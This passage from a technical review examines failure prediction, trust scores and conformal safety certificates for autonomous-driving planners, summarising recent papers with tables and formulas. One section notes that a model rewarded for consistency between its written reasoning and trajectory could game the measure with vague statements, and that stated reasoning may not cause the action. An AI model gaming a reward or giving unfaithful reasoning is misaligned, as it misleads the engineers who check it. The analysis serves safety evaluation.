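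The mechanism should work for driving, but the settings may need to change. The best stretches lasted about 2.5 to 4.5 seconds, and a car at 15 m/s covers roughly 40 to 70 metres in that time. A score taken over a whole run can also peak after the failure, too late for an alarm to help.

Another approach is to predict failure from the network's internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, using a small network called a probe. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a probe for robot arms in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*. They trained it on the steps before each failure because they reasoned that later steps would teach it what a failed run looks like, not what leads to one. They counted only alarms raised no later than the failure. The probe adds 0.12 milliseconds per step on a graphics processor.

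They compared it with simpler scores. One measured whether the current activations lay closer to those of past failures or past successes, and another, called STAC, measured inconsistency among the robot's planned actions. The figures below, from simulated tasks, summarise how many failures each method caught in time while keeping false alarms below 40%. Random alarms would score 20 at most.

| Method (robot arm) | Familiar tasks | Skills absent from training |
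|---|---|---|
| Distance to past failures and successes | 71.2 | 15.9 |
| Probe | 67.8 | 39.0 |
| Inconsistency of planned actions | 24.6 | 21.5 |

The distance score was the best of the three on familiar tasks but worse than random alarms on new skills. Someone who compared the scores only on familiar tasks would therefore have chosen the wrong monitor for new skills. Action inconsistency also performed weakly, which is another reason to be wary of sample spread.

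Podolinsky and colleagues also ask what share of alarms are real, which depends on how common failures are:

P(failure | alarm) = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR),

where π is the share of runs that fail, TPR is the share of failures that trigger an alarm and FPR is the share of successful runs that do. On familiar tasks they could guarantee that at least 58% to 71% of alarms were real, depending on the settings. Robot arms fail often in these tests, but cars rarely do. Suppose one driving plan in 10,000 is dangerous, and a monitor catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of safe plans. Only about one alarm in 560 is then real, and a planner producing ten plans a second would trigger a false alarm every two seconds. AUROC doesn't reveal this problem because it doesn't depend on how common failures are.

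Out-of-distribution scores need no examples of failure. A program records the planner's activations for the training scenes, then measures how far the activations for the current scene lie from them, often in standard deviations. A high score means the scene is unfamiliar, but not necessarily dangerous. A street decorated for a carnival may be far from anything in the training data and still be easy to drive through. A scene in which a child runs out between parked cars may look much like thousands of training scenes until the last second. The scores are therefore better suited to detecting that a fleet has entered new conditions than to rejecting individual plans.

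### Confidence scores in driving models

*Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Mammen and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including Alpamayo 1.5, on questions about driving scenes, first with clean images and then with added glare, fog, motion blur or simulated dirt on the lens. The table gives the results, in per cent, for 1,117 questions about objects in city scenes. Each cell shows the value for clean images, then the value with glare.

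| Model | Correct answers | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 50.0, 45.1 | 51.7, 55.2 | 19.1, 21.9 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 44.5, 37.2 | 64.7, 52.1 | 29.5, 40.4 |
| Qwen3.5 | 42.1, 29.5 | 67.0, 60.0 | 49.5, 63.4 |
| Gemma 4 | 38.0, 29.8 | 63.5, 55.1 | 54.7, 63.3 |
| DriveFusionQA | 35.3, 36.4 | 61.6, 54.9 | 23.8, 22.0 |

Glare lowered Qwen3.5's accuracy by 12.6 points and raised its calibration error by 13.9. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence barely changed, from about 92% with clean images to 93% with glare.

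On a second set of questions, taken from French driving theory tests, DriveFusionQA had the lowest ECE of the five models, 13.5%, and an AUROC of 49%. This resembles the constant score in the worked example. However, Mammen and colleagues computed the ECE from the model's stated confidence and the AUROC from a separate uncertainty score, which combines entropy with how much the image contributed to the answer. The stated confidence may therefore separate right from wrong answers better or worse than the AUROC suggests.

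These experiments also measure answers to questions, not trajectories. Alpamayo 1.5 answers through a text interface, and its trajectory decoder could be more or less reliable than its answers. A developer who wants to use such a score to reject trajectories would have to repeat the tests on them.

*How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025) comes closer to scoring the driving itself. Its system uses the last few camera frames to predict the probability that the car will stay on the track for a given number of future frames. The researchers tested it on a simulated racing car and on small physical ones. One version forecasts future images, and a network then evaluates whether they look safe. Forecast errors accumulate, so the network receives images increasingly unlike its training data. The researchers adapt it during use without new labels. They found that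 predicting a calibrated probability over long periods was easier than predicting a plain "safe" or "unsafe". Staying on a track is much simpler than driving in traffic, but the event is well defined, and a regulator could check the predicted probability against the outcomes.

### Blending in a simpler forecast

A trust score is more useful if the planner acts on it. *Enhancing System Self-Awareness and Trust of AI* (Ullrich, Mujirishvili and Graichen, 2025) presents TrustMHE, a method in which the planner acts on a trust score for forecasts of other road users, not for the car's own plan. A neural network predicts several possible paths for each nearby vehicle, and the planner uses these predictions to evaluate its own candidate paths.

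The program looks back at a forecast it made a short time ago and measures how far the vehicles ended up from their predicted positions. It combines these distances into an error score d, giving more weight to paths that the network considered likely. The fresh reliability estimate is 2/(1 + e^d), which is 1 for no error, 0.54 for d = 1 and 0.09 for d = 3. The program mixes this with the previous estimate, in proportions of 75% and 25%, to get a weight ω. The planner then uses

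traffic cost = ω × cost under the learned forecast + (1 − ω) × cost under a simple forecast,

where the simple forecast assumes that every vehicle carries on as it is moving now. If ω starts at 1 and the next error score is 1, ω drops to 0.65. The planner's behaviour therefore changes gradually, without the sudden switch to a fallback planner that many safety designs use.

Ullrich and colleagues chose past forecasting errors over an out-of-distribution score because prediction networks are meant to generalise, so an unfamiliar scene doesn't necessarily produce a bad forecast. They tested the method in a driving simulator with overtaking, junction and urban scenarios, and kept each run going after a crash to collect more difficult encounters.

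| | Without TrustMHE (144 runs) | With TrustMHE (720 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Average crashes per run | 1.74 | 1.06 |
| Runs without a crash | 36% | 51% |
| Progress along the route | 72.6% | 73.0% |

The method reduced crashes by more than chance would explain, without reducing progress. But about half the runs still contained a crash, so the planner, which drove poorly to begin with, is still not safe.

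It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from the trust score. Looking back over one time step worked about as well as looking back over 30, which is odd if the score works by detecting deterioration in the forecasts. Mixing in a fixed share of the simple forecast might help just as much. The study compares TrustMHE only with the learned forecast, so a test with ω fixed at, say, 0.7 would be useful.

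Averaging can hide serious errors here too. If the network predicts nine vehicles perfectly and misplaces a tenth by 10 metres, the average error is only 1 metre, though the tenth vehicle may be the one about to hit the self-driving car. The score also can reveal a bad forecast only after it has gone wrong.

### Weighting a language model's advice

Cui, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *C-TRAIL*, use a general-purpose language model, GPT-4o, as an adviser and adjust how much the planner relies on it. A program describes the nearby vehicles in text and asks the model five times where each one is in relation to the car, for example "ahead" or "left behind". It also asks which of five actions to take, such as speeding up or turning left. For each vehicle, the program measures how well the five replies agree:

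agreement = share of the most common reply − 0.3 × entropy of the replies.

Five identical replies give a result of 1. If four replies agree and one differs, the result is 0.8 − 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.65, and a split of three, one and one gives 0.31. The program averages the results over the vehicles, then sharply reduces the trust score if the recommended action doesn't fit the car's speed, acceleration, heading and lane.

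The planner is a tree search, which tries out sequences of actions in simulation and favours those that work well. The trust score multiplies the weight of the language model's recommendation in this search, so at zero trust only the simulated results count. Trust also scales the counts of a Dirichlet distribution from which the program draws the recommendation. Because it multiplies every count by the same factor, lowering trust makes individual draws more variable but leaves the average recommendation unchanged, although Cui and colleagues describe low trust as flattening the distribution. Low trust therefore reduces the language model's influence mainly through the weight in the search.

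Over four simulated scenarios and two sets of recorded German traffic, Cui and colleagues report that average position error fell by 40.2% and final position error by 51.7% compared with earlier methods. The success rate rose by 16.9 percentage points. They also removed parts of the system one at a time, with these success rates in the simulated scenarios:

| Version | Highway | Merge | Roundabout | Intersection |
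|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 88.3% | 87.1% | 85.2% | 84.2% |
| No smoothing of trust over time | 82.3% | 81.0% | 79.8% | 77.6% |
| Full trust in every stated relation | 72.4% | 70.1% | 68.5% | 65.7% |
| Standard search without the recommendation | 63.5% | 60.2% | 58.7% | 55.3% |

The recommendation contributes more than the trust score, but the trust score still adds 16 to 18 points. Without it, the system does about as well on the highway as DiLu, the strongest competitor, which succeeds 73.2% of the time. DiLu uses a language model's output without assessing it. The paper's conclusion attributes the largest loss, 18.5 points, to unfamiliar environments, but that figure matches the ordinary intersection test in the table. In the unfamiliar tests, which had denser traffic and sometimes an extra lane, the complete system lost 1.7 points on average and DiLu lost 8.4.

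Success here means meeting a 2-metre tolerance, and none of the reported metrics is a collision rate. The task also makes the language model look more necessary than it is, because the model's input text contains every vehicle's coordinates, and a few lines of ordinary code could work out which vehicles are ahead. GPT-4o got 63.4% of these relations right before filtering and 86.1% afterwards, so part of the trust score's benefit comes from repairing errors that the design introduced.

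Cui and colleagues tested the score by replacing 40% of the stated relations with random wrong ones. Trust fell from 0.87 to 0.43, but the drop took six one-second steps. Random errors are also relatively easy to catch because they tend to make the model's replies disagree, whereas a mistake repeated in all five replies leaves them in perfect agreement.

Low trust can also be dangerous. In one failure, the filter removed an approaching vehicle from the scene description because its relation had scored badly, and the planner treated the lane as clear. A planner should be more careful when it is unsure where a vehicle is, rather than ignore the vehicle. When trust is very low or the language model is slow, the planner goes back to searching without advice. This fallback is unreliable, since a plain tree search succeeded in only 22.3% of the unfamiliar highway tests.

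The system currently takes about 18 seconds per decision but is meant to make a new plan every 5 to 10 seconds, so slow replies would be normal. Cui and colleagues concede that formally verifying the safety of planners that use language models is still an open problem. Their trust score may improve average driving, but it doesn't limit what the planner can do when the score is wrong.

### Matching the reasoning to the driving

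Vision-language-action models offer one more signal because they output a written decision as well as a trajectory. If the decision is to stop for a pedestrian but the trajectory accelerates, at least one of them is wrong.

NVIDIA's researchers measure this agreement in *Alpamayo-R1*. A program translates the trajectory into simple actions, such as braking or steering left, and compares them with the decision in the written reasoning. The model scores 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The researchers included this score in the reward for a final round of reinforcement learning, which makes high-reward outputs more likely, and they report that consistency improved by 37%. This is a relative gain, so it doesn't show how often the two still disagree. Agreement could have risen from 50% to about 69%, or from 70% to about 96%.

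Rewarding a model for scoring well on a measure also makes that measure less informative. A model can raise its consistency by driving as it has written, but also by writing decisions that fit almost any trajectory, such as "continue with caution". Developers should therefore use a method that played no part in training to check whether the written decisions and trajectories agree.

High agreement between the model's stated reasoning and its action doesn't establish that the reasoning caused the action, because both come from the same camera images and largely the same network. Suppose the car ahead brakes just before a crossing where a pedestrian is waiting. The model may write that it is slowing for the pedestrian while the trajectory depends entirely on the brake lights. The words and the action match, but on the next street, with a pedestrian and no car ahead, the model might write the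 same sentence and not slow down.

An engineer can test whether a planner's stated reasoning affects its driving by changing only the reasoning. The engineer keeps the images and random seed fixed, replaces "slow for the pedestrian" with "the crossing is clear", and generates the trajectory again. If the car brakes as before, the sentence had no influence on the braking. If the trajectory changes, the reasoning affects the driving, so a mistake in the reasoning could cause a crash.

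Reasoning that controls the action can still be false. If a model mistakes a green light for a red one, writes that it will stop, and then stops, its words and trajectory are perfectly consistent, but the car behind may hit it. Disagreement between the two is therefore more useful to measure than agreement. A developer could report how often the words and trajectory conflict, and how much more often those plans lead to a collision or near miss than other plans.

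## Statistical certificates from recorded drives

A planner's confidence is more useful if engineers know how wrong it tends to be. Conformal prediction measures the planner's errors on recorded drives not used in training, then uses them to calculate a bound with a stated coverage, the proportion of cases in which it holds. The method doesn't need access to the network's internals, so it works for generative planners, and the bound is valid even if the planner's predictions are poor. This statistical guarantee limits how often the bound fails over many drives, but it doesn't rule out a failure on any particular drive.

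### The rank argument

Suppose a planner predicts how much clearance each of its plans will leave. An engineer can then use a recording of where everyone went to calculate the clearance a plan would have left. The score is the predicted clearance minus the clearance calculated from the recording, so a score of 0.8 metres means the planner overestimated the clearance by 0.8 metres.

The engineer takes one score from each of nine recorded drives and wants to bound the score of a tenth. If nothing sets the tenth drive apart, all ten drives are equally likely to have the largest score, so the tenth has a one-in-ten chance. The engineer can therefore subtract the largest of the nine recorded scores from the clearance predicted for the tenth drive, and the real clearance will fall below the result at most 10% of the time.

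With n calibration drives and a permitted failure rate η, the engineer sorts the scores from smallest to largest and uses the one in position

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − η)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. The new score is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to n + 1 among all the scores, and it exceeds the chosen one only if its rank is above k. It therefore stays within the bound with probability k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − η. Ties between scores can only raise this probability. The method is called split conformal prediction because the developer splits the calibration drives from the training drives.

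The argument assumes only that the calibration drives and the new drive are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. It requires no assumptions about the network or the distribution of its errors. Drives picked independently from the same population are exchangeable. A thousand moments from ten drives are not a thousand exchangeable cases, because moments from the same drive share the weather, the streets and often the same badly predicted vehicle.

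### A certified clearance

In *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection*, Chang and Ahmed (2026) applied this to 300 sessions from nuPlan, a collection of recorded city driving, with 100 each from Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. From each session they took one moment when a planner had to choose among 15 four-second candidate trajectories. They calibrated on 150 sessions and tested on the other 150.

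They scored only the candidate that the program selected. Suppose all 15 candidates have an actual clearance of 1 metre and the predictions are off by random amounts. A program that picks the highest predicted clearance then picks the most overestimated candidate, so errors measured on randomly chosen candidates would understate its error. The score also accounts for road users the planner ignored. The prediction software follows at most 12 of them, but the actual clearance is the distance to the nearest of all the recorded vehicles, pedestrians and bicycles. Anyone missing from the recording still has no effect on the score.

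The program treats each road user as a rectangle, calculates the gap along the car's length and the gap along its width, and uses the larger as the margin. If another car is 3 metres ahead and 4 metres to the side, the nearest corners are 5 metres apart, but the program uses 4. Chang and Ahmed prove that the true clearance is never smaller than this margin, so a lower bound on the margin is also a lower bound on clearance.

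With 150 calibration sessions and η = 0.10, k is 136, and the 136th smallest score was 1.43 metres. Subtracting this correction from a predicted clearance of 2.0 metres gives a certified clearance of 0.57 metres. A plan receives a certificate if the result is zero or more, and 68.7% of test plans did (the certificate rate). At η = 0.05, k is 144 and the correction rises to 3.66 metres. The result for the same plan is then −1.66 metres, so it gets no certificate, and the certificate rate falls to 40.7%.

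The 10% bound held in 93.3% of the 150 test sessions. The 95% interval for that rate is about 88% to 96%, so the result is consistent with the 90% guarantee but is not a very strong test of it.

### Why averaging the worst futures helped

The program subtracts the same correction from the predicted clearance of every plan. In the version above, the planner uses one forecast of how the traffic will move. The forecast is usually close, but in a few scenes another driver does something different and the predicted clearance is metres too high. Those few scenes determine the size of the correction, so the program subtracts 1.43 metres in all the quiet scenes too.

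Chang and Ahmed's alternative uses Conditional Value-at-Risk (CVaR), a measure of how bad the worst outcomes are on average. The program samples many possible futures, calculates the clearance M in each, and averages the lowest share β of the results:

CVaR_β(M) = (1/β) ∫₀^β F⁻¹(u) du,

where F⁻¹(u) is the clearance that a share u of the futures falls below. Suppose 18 of 20 sampled futures leave 3 metres, and in the other two a neighbouring car cuts in and leaves 0.4 or 0.2 metres. With β = 0.10, the CVaR is the average of the two worst, 0.3 metres. If the neighbour really does cut in and leaves 0.2 metres, a single forecast of 3 metres is 2.8 metres too optimistic, but the CVaR is only 0.1 metres too optimistic. If the neighbour stays in its lane, the CVaR is far too pessimistic, but pessimism gives a negative score and so doesn't increase the correction.

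CVaR reduces the predicted clearance only in scenes where some of the sampled futures are bad. Calibration then had little error left to remove, so its correction fell to 0.03 metres and more plans qualified for a certificate.

| Prediction and permitted failure rate | Correction | Bound held | Certificate rate | False certification rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single forecast, 10% | 1.43 m | 93.3% | 68.7% | 0.7% |
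| CVaR (β = 0.10), 10% | 0.03 m | 96.7% | 87.3% | 2.0% |
| Single forecast, 5% | 3.66 m | 96.7% | 40.7% | 0.7% |
| CVaR (β = 0.10), 5% | 0.24 m | 97.3% | 84.0% | 1.3% |

The false certification rate is the share of test sessions in which a certified plan would have overlapped a recorded road user. With CVaR at the 10% level, it rose from 0.7% (one session) to 2.0% (three sessions), a difference that could be due to chance. The guarantee doesn't depend on the sampled futures being realistic. Completely unrealistic futures would produce large scores and increase the correction, so few plans would be certified, but the bound would still hold as often as stated.

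### Certified and wrong

The theorem limits the share of all plans that are both certified and wrong. A passenger in a car with a certified plan cares more about the share of certified plans that are wrong, which can be much higher. If 12 of 100 plans receive certificates and 10 of those are false, the rate of certified and wrong plans is 10%, which the theorem permits, but five in six certificates are false. In the nuPlan test, one of 103 certificates was false with the single forecast and three of 131 with CVaR. These are good results, but the theorem doesn't guarantee them.

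The guarantee is also marginal, meaning it holds on average over the whole mixture of drives. When Chang and Ahmed calibrated each city separately, using 50 sessions, the single-forecast correction was 0.15 metres in Pittsburgh, 0.66 in Boston and 2.70 in Singapore. A plan with a predicted clearance of 2.0 metres would be certified in Pittsburgh, with 1.85 metres to spare, but not in Singapore. The pooled correction of 1.43 metres is probably too strict for Pittsburgh and too lenient for Singapore, though 50 sessions are few and a few large errors caused the Singapore figure. With CVaR, the corrections stayed between 0.02 and 0.24 metres.

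The planner in these tests, PDM-Closed, is rule-based. It shifts the planned route sideways, tries different speeds and scores the results with a formula. The theorem would also cover a generative planner and its random draws if the developer fixed the whole procedure before calibration, including the number of samples, the temperature and the ranking method. But the correction is specific to the procedure that produced the scores, so a generative planner would need its own, and the results don't indicate how large it would be. It is also unclear which selection rule the published certificates cover. Chang and Ahmed describe PDM-Closed's selection as unchanged, but their program picked a different candidate than PDM-Closed did in about 90% of the sessions.

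These tests were open-loop. Chang and Ahmed also ran a closed-loop simulation of 50 scenarios, in which their program replaced PDM-Closed's choice when that choice had a negative predicted margin and a better candidate existed. The program kept the original choice in 93.2% of 5,409 planning steps, and the changes in clearance were small enough to be due to chance. This version used the predicted margin without the correction, and they claim no guarantee for it.

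### Calibrating safe and unsafe plans separately

*Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Marques, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model as a monitor instead of predicting clearance. The model receives the front camera image with the planned path drawn on it and classifies the plan as safe or unsafe. A plan counts as unsafe if following it for 2.5 seconds causes a collision in simulation. When prompted directly, the general-purpose model Qwen3-VL flagged 4.6% of the unsafe plans, and NVIDIA's Cosmos-Reason2 flagged 39.1%.

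A monitor with ordinary conformal calibration can still miss most unsafe plans. About 16% of the test images showed unsafe plans, so a monitor that recognised every safe plan but missed 60% of the unsafe ones would be right 90% of the time and satisfy a 90% marginal guarantee.

Per-label calibration prevents this by applying the rank argument to the unsafe plans alone. The score is 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the correct label. With 99 unsafe calibration plans and η = 0.10, k is 90. If the 90th smallest score is 0.93, the monitor raises an alarm whenever the model gives "unsafe" a probability of at least 7%. A new unsafe plan exchangeable with those 99 will then trigger the alarm at least 90% of the time, however rare unsafe plans are. The safe label gets its own threshold, so the monitor can output safe, unsafe, both or neither. It raises an alarm whenever the output includes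 unsafe.

Marques and colleagues also replaced the model's stated answer with the output of a probe of its internal activations, and gave more weight to calibration cases that resemble the current scene. The table gives percentages for Qwen3-VL, then Cosmos-Reason2.

| Version | Unsafe plans flagged | Safe plans flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 4.6, 39.1 | 0.3, 1.9 |
| Complete method, but one threshold for both labels | 70.9, 66.7 | 15.4, 11.9 |
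| Complete method, but all calibration cases weighted equally | 77.5, 80.5 | 27.7, 30.4 |
| Complete method | 89.6, 88.4 | 51.8, 44.5 |

The version in the third row has per-label calibration, so in theory it catches at least 90% of unsafe plans, but it missed that target by about ten points, probably because the exchangeability assumption failed. The 40,455 images come from only 90 simulated runs of 30 scenarios, so many are nearly identical. The test scenarios, taken from the benchmark Fail2Drive, also differ from the calibration scenarios. Marques and colleagues acknowledge both problems. The complete method came close to 90% on the test scenarios, but that is an experimental result and could differ on other scenarios.

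False alarms make the monitor impractical as a trigger for braking. Even in this test set, where unsafe plans are common, about three alarms in four were false. The output contained both labels for 38% of the images with Qwen3-VL and 34% with Cosmos-Reason2. Marques and colleagues suggest that the car could respond to these ambiguous cases differently from clear alarms. A planner with several candidates might also use the monitor to choose among them, since a false alarm would then only make the car switch to another plan.

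### Reachable sets fitted to recordings

*Safety Evaluation of Motion Plans Using Trajectory Predictors* (Chakraborty, Feng and colleagues, 2025) starts from a learned forecast instead of Pek and Althoff's worst-case reachable sets, which soon cover much of the road. The forecast gives several possible movements for each road user, each with a probability and an ellipse of likely positions. An optimiser sizes the ellipses so that together they cover a small area but contain most of the predicted probability. Calibration then enlarges them. The calibration score is the factor by which the ellipses would have had to grow to contain the road user's actual position.

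The factors measure how overconfident the forecasts were. Six time steps ahead, the variances had to be multiplied by 32 when the forecast allowed five possible movements, and by 53 when it allowed only one. With five movements, this makes each ellipse 5.6 times as wide. More alternatives help because one of them is usually close to what happened.

Chakraborty and colleagues trained the predictor on recordings from Singapore and tested the monitor there and in Boston. Because the recordings contained no collisions, they created some by changing the car's path so that the car hit another road user.

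| Method | Missed collisions (Singapore, Boston) | False alarms (Singapore, Boston) |
|---|---|---|
| Uncalibrated 99% ellipses | 33.3%, 51.9% | 1.2%, 1.2% |
| Calibrated ellipses | 3.0%, 13.0% | 8.6%, 5.2% |
| Calibrated ellipses with a fallback | 0%, 3.7% | 13.4%, 9.9% |
| Worst-case reachable sets | 0%, 0% | 43.7%, 45.4% |

Calibration removed most of the misses, but some returned in Boston. The percentages are consistent with one miss in 33 collisions in the first city and seven in 54 in Boston, so part of the increase could be chance. The calibrated sets also contained the real position only about 90% of the time in both cities, short of the 95% target, which is a clearer sign of a problem. With 35,220 calibration examples, chance could not explain a five-point gap if the examples were independent. They probably weren't, because many likely came from the same few streets and minutes.

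The fallback compares each new observation with the forecast and updates a confidence value between 0.3 and 1. Lower confidence enlarges the ellipses, and if it drops below 0.75, the program switches to larger sets based on how hard each road user might steer or accelerate. This fallback is a sensible response to distribution shift, but the conformal guarantee doesn't cover it.

These sets cause fewer false alarms, but some permitted movements fall outside them. Each guarantee covers only one road user at one time step. If ten road users each have a 95% guarantee, the probability that all ten stay inside their sets is only guaranteed to be at least 50%.

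### Individual scenes, whole plans and rare failures

Engineers would prefer conditional coverage, a bound that holds with 90% probability in a particular scene rather than on average. Marques and colleagues cite a proof that no method can provide this from finite data without further assumptions about the distribution. An exact scene almost never occurs twice, so engineers can't tell from the calibration data whether it belongs to the 10% where the bound fails. Only a bound too wide to be useful would be safe in every possible case. Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros (2026) note the same limit for their robot planner in *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics*. Its guarantee covers an average over planning problems and is "not a per-task guarantee".

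Coverage is possible for groups of scenes. Shu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees*, calibrate forecasts separately for different kinds of driving scenario in nuPlan. This requires enough data for each group, and the most dangerous kinds of scene tend to have the fewest recordings.

A plan also has many time steps, and their failure rates add up. *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (Liang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) proves this for whole trajectories with the union bound, the rule that the probability of at least one failure is no more than the sum of the separate probabilities. If each of the 40 steps in a four-second plan is safe with 99.9% probability, the bound guarantees only 96% for the whole plan. *Heterogeneous Predictor-based Risk-Aware Planning with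 Conformal Prediction in Dense, Uncertain Environments* (Yang, Lee and Han, 2025) divides the permitted failure rate by the number of steps. A 99.9% guarantee for the 40-step plan then requires 99.9975% at each step.

Natraj and colleagues avoid the sum by using one score per trajectory, the largest error at any step. Chang and Ahmed also use a single score, the smallest clearance over the plan. Using the same allowance at every step makes the early bounds wider than necessary, since forecasts for the next half-second are much better than those for the fourth second. Shu and colleagues get narrower bounds for the early steps by using a copula, a model of how the errors at different steps vary together.

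The same problem applies to a whole drive, because a car makes thousands of plans. Chang and Ahmed's theorem covers every plan in a session if the session's score is the worst error in any of them. But they tested only one plan per session, so the 1.43-metre correction does not cover a whole drive. For the same sessions, a correction that covered every plan would be at least as large, and probably much larger.

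Rare failures need many recordings. The position k must not exceed n, or there is no score to use and the bound is infinite. This requires

n ≥ 1/η − 1.

Certifying a failure rate of 10% requires at least nine calibration drives, 0.1% requires 999, and one in a million requires 999,999. With exactly 999 drives, the correction for a 0.1% rate equals the largest error among them, so one strange drive can make every certificate unobtainable. The 150 sessions in the nuPlan study were too few to certify any failure rate below about 0.66%. Even 0.1% per drive is poor by the standards of road safety, as it would permit 1,000 failures in a million trips.

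### When the car changes the traffic

A self-driving car can break exchangeability by driving differently from the recorded drives. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a pedestrian who crosses in front of a slow car. Recordings of such crossings are not exchangeable with a new case in which the car accelerates, because the pedestrian may now stop or run. The problem is circular, because the car's plan depends on how much room the calibration assigns to the pedestrian, but the room needed depends on how the pedestrian responds to the plan.

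Some planning methods assume that the car's actions don't affect how obstacles move, and Yang, Lee and Han state this assumption explicitly. It may be reasonable for a robot passing distant pedestrians, but merging into dense traffic depends on other drivers making room.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues change the plan in small, controlled steps. The car starts with a large allowance, for example 2 metres around the pedestrian's predicted path, and drives that plan many times while recording what happens. Suppose the recordings show that 1.2 metres would have been enough. Before the program adopts a bolder plan, it calculates how much further the change could move the pedestrian:

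extra allowance = β_T × largest change in the car's controls,

where β_T limits how strongly people can react. If β_T is 0.5 metres for each m/s² and the new plan changes the acceleration by 1 m/s², the next allowance is 1.7 metres. The car then drives the new plan, records again and repeats the process. In simulations of a car with a pedestrian and of a quadcopter, the guarantees held from one update to the next.

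The weak point is β_T, because the theory requires a small change in the car's driving to have only a small effect on the pedestrian's path. A pedestrian at the kerb may be about to decide whether to cross, and a slight change in the car's speed could determine whether they wait or step out. A β_T large enough to cover such decisions may prevent the car from ever changing its plan by much.

*Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) calls the same effect "endogenous distribution shift" and also recalibrates after each change in the car's behaviour. In simulations with two or three road users, its success rate was up to 9.6% better than other conformal methods'. However, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues point out that an earlier method of repeated recalibration has a guarantee only once the process settles down, which it may not do.

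A software update is also a change of policy, usually a bigger one than these methods are designed for. The developer can easily run the new version on the old recordings and calculate new scores, but only once or twice. If engineers improve the planner by studying where it failed on the calibration drives, its errors there will be smaller than on new drives. Chang and Ahmed's theorem excludes this by requiring the developer to choose the procedure without using the calibration results. At a failure rate of 0.1%, a developer who follows this requirement strictly would need at least 999 new drives for every release.

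### Allowing for distribution shift

Adaptive conformal prediction adjusts the bound while the car drives. After each outcome, the program updates the failure rate it calibrates for:

next rate = current rate + γ × (target rate − miss),

where "miss" is 1 if the last bound failed and 0 if it held. With a target of 10% and γ = 0.05, one failure lowers the working rate from 10% to 5.5%, which widens the next bound. One success raises it from 10% to 10.5%. The two balance when one bound in ten fails, so the long-run failure rate approaches the target without any assumption of exchangeability. Liang and colleagues use an adaptive method of this kind for a planner that reacts to new sensor readings.

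The guarantee now holds only on average over time, which is a serious weakness for driving. A quiet hour on the motorway can offset ten bad seconds at a junction. Each success also narrows the bound, so after that quiet hour the car may reach the next difficult junction with too little margin.

Weighted conformal prediction keeps a guarantee for each new case, but the developer must know how conditions have changed. Suppose a developer has 200 calibration drives, ten of them in rain, and plans to launch in a city where half of all driving is in rain. Each rainy drive then gets a weight of 10 and each dry one about 0.53. The weighted set is only as informative as about 38 equally weighted drives, and the correction depends largely on the ten rainy ones. The developer also has to assume that people drive the same way in rain in both places. If the new city has snow and the recordings have none,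 weighting cannot correct for the difference.

Robust methods require less knowledge of the new conditions but produce wider bounds. *When Environments Shift* (2026) trains a diffusion model to generate the forecast errors likely under the new conditions, which takes less computing than generating whole trajectories. It then widens the bound to allow for a distance of up to r between the generated errors and the real ones. For example, suppose the distance is total variation, the largest difference in any event's probability between two distributions. If r is 5 percentage points, a 90% bound in the new city requires calibration at 95% in the old one. In Chang and Ahmed's single-forecast version, that would increase the correction from 1.43 to 3.66 metres. If r is 10 points or more, no finite bound can guarantee 90%. Someone also has to choose r before the car has driven in the new city.

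### Unlucky calibration sets and PAC-Bayes bounds

The 90% coverage in split conformal prediction is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new drives. A developer has only one calibration set, which may contain unusually easy drives. With 150 sessions and k = 136, the true coverage for a particular set will usually be between about 85% and 94%.

PAC bounds, short for "probably approximately correct", address this by stating two probabilities: the coverage, and the confidence that the calibration set was good enough to deliver it. In the version that Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues use, the developer calibrates for a stricter failure rate,

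η − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n),

where δ is the accepted chance of a misleading calibration set. For 90% coverage with 95% confidence from 150 drives, the square root is almost exactly 0.10, so the stricter rate is nearly zero and the correction has to be the largest of the 150 errors. An exact calculation for independent drives is less severe and allows the 142nd, still well above the 136th. With 35,220 independent examples, as many as Chakraborty and colleagues had, the allowance shrinks to 0.65 percentage points.

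A PAC-Bayes bound applies to the training process itself. Before training, the developer chooses a probability distribution P over possible network weights. Training produces another distribution, Q, and the car uses weights drawn from Q. With probability at least 1 − δ over n independent training drives,

true failure rate ≤ observed failure rate + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n),

where KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far training has moved the weights' distribution from P. The bound holds for every Q at once, so the developer can choose Q after seeing the data and doesn't have to reserve any drives for calibration.

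The resulting bound is loose. If a planner fails on 1% of 10,000 training drives, KL(Q‖P) is 500 and δ is 5%, the bound on its true failure rate is about 17%. For networks with billions of weights, the divergence can be so large that the bound exceeds 100%, which makes it useless. The bound also applies to the average over networks drawn from Q, whereas a manufacturer normally installs one fixed network in every car. If the same planner failed on 1% of 10,000 drives not used in training, the standard upper confidence limit on its failure rate would be about 1.2%. A developer who can keep some recordings out of training will therefore usually get a much tighter bound by testing the finished planner on them.

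## Simulation experiments

Closed-loop simulation shows how a planner handles the consequences of its own plans, which recorded drives can't show. Engineers can also repeat a dangerous situation thousands of times in simulation without hurting anyone. Most published results for generative planners come from a few public benchmarks, each of which summarizes driving performance in one score.

### What goes into a score

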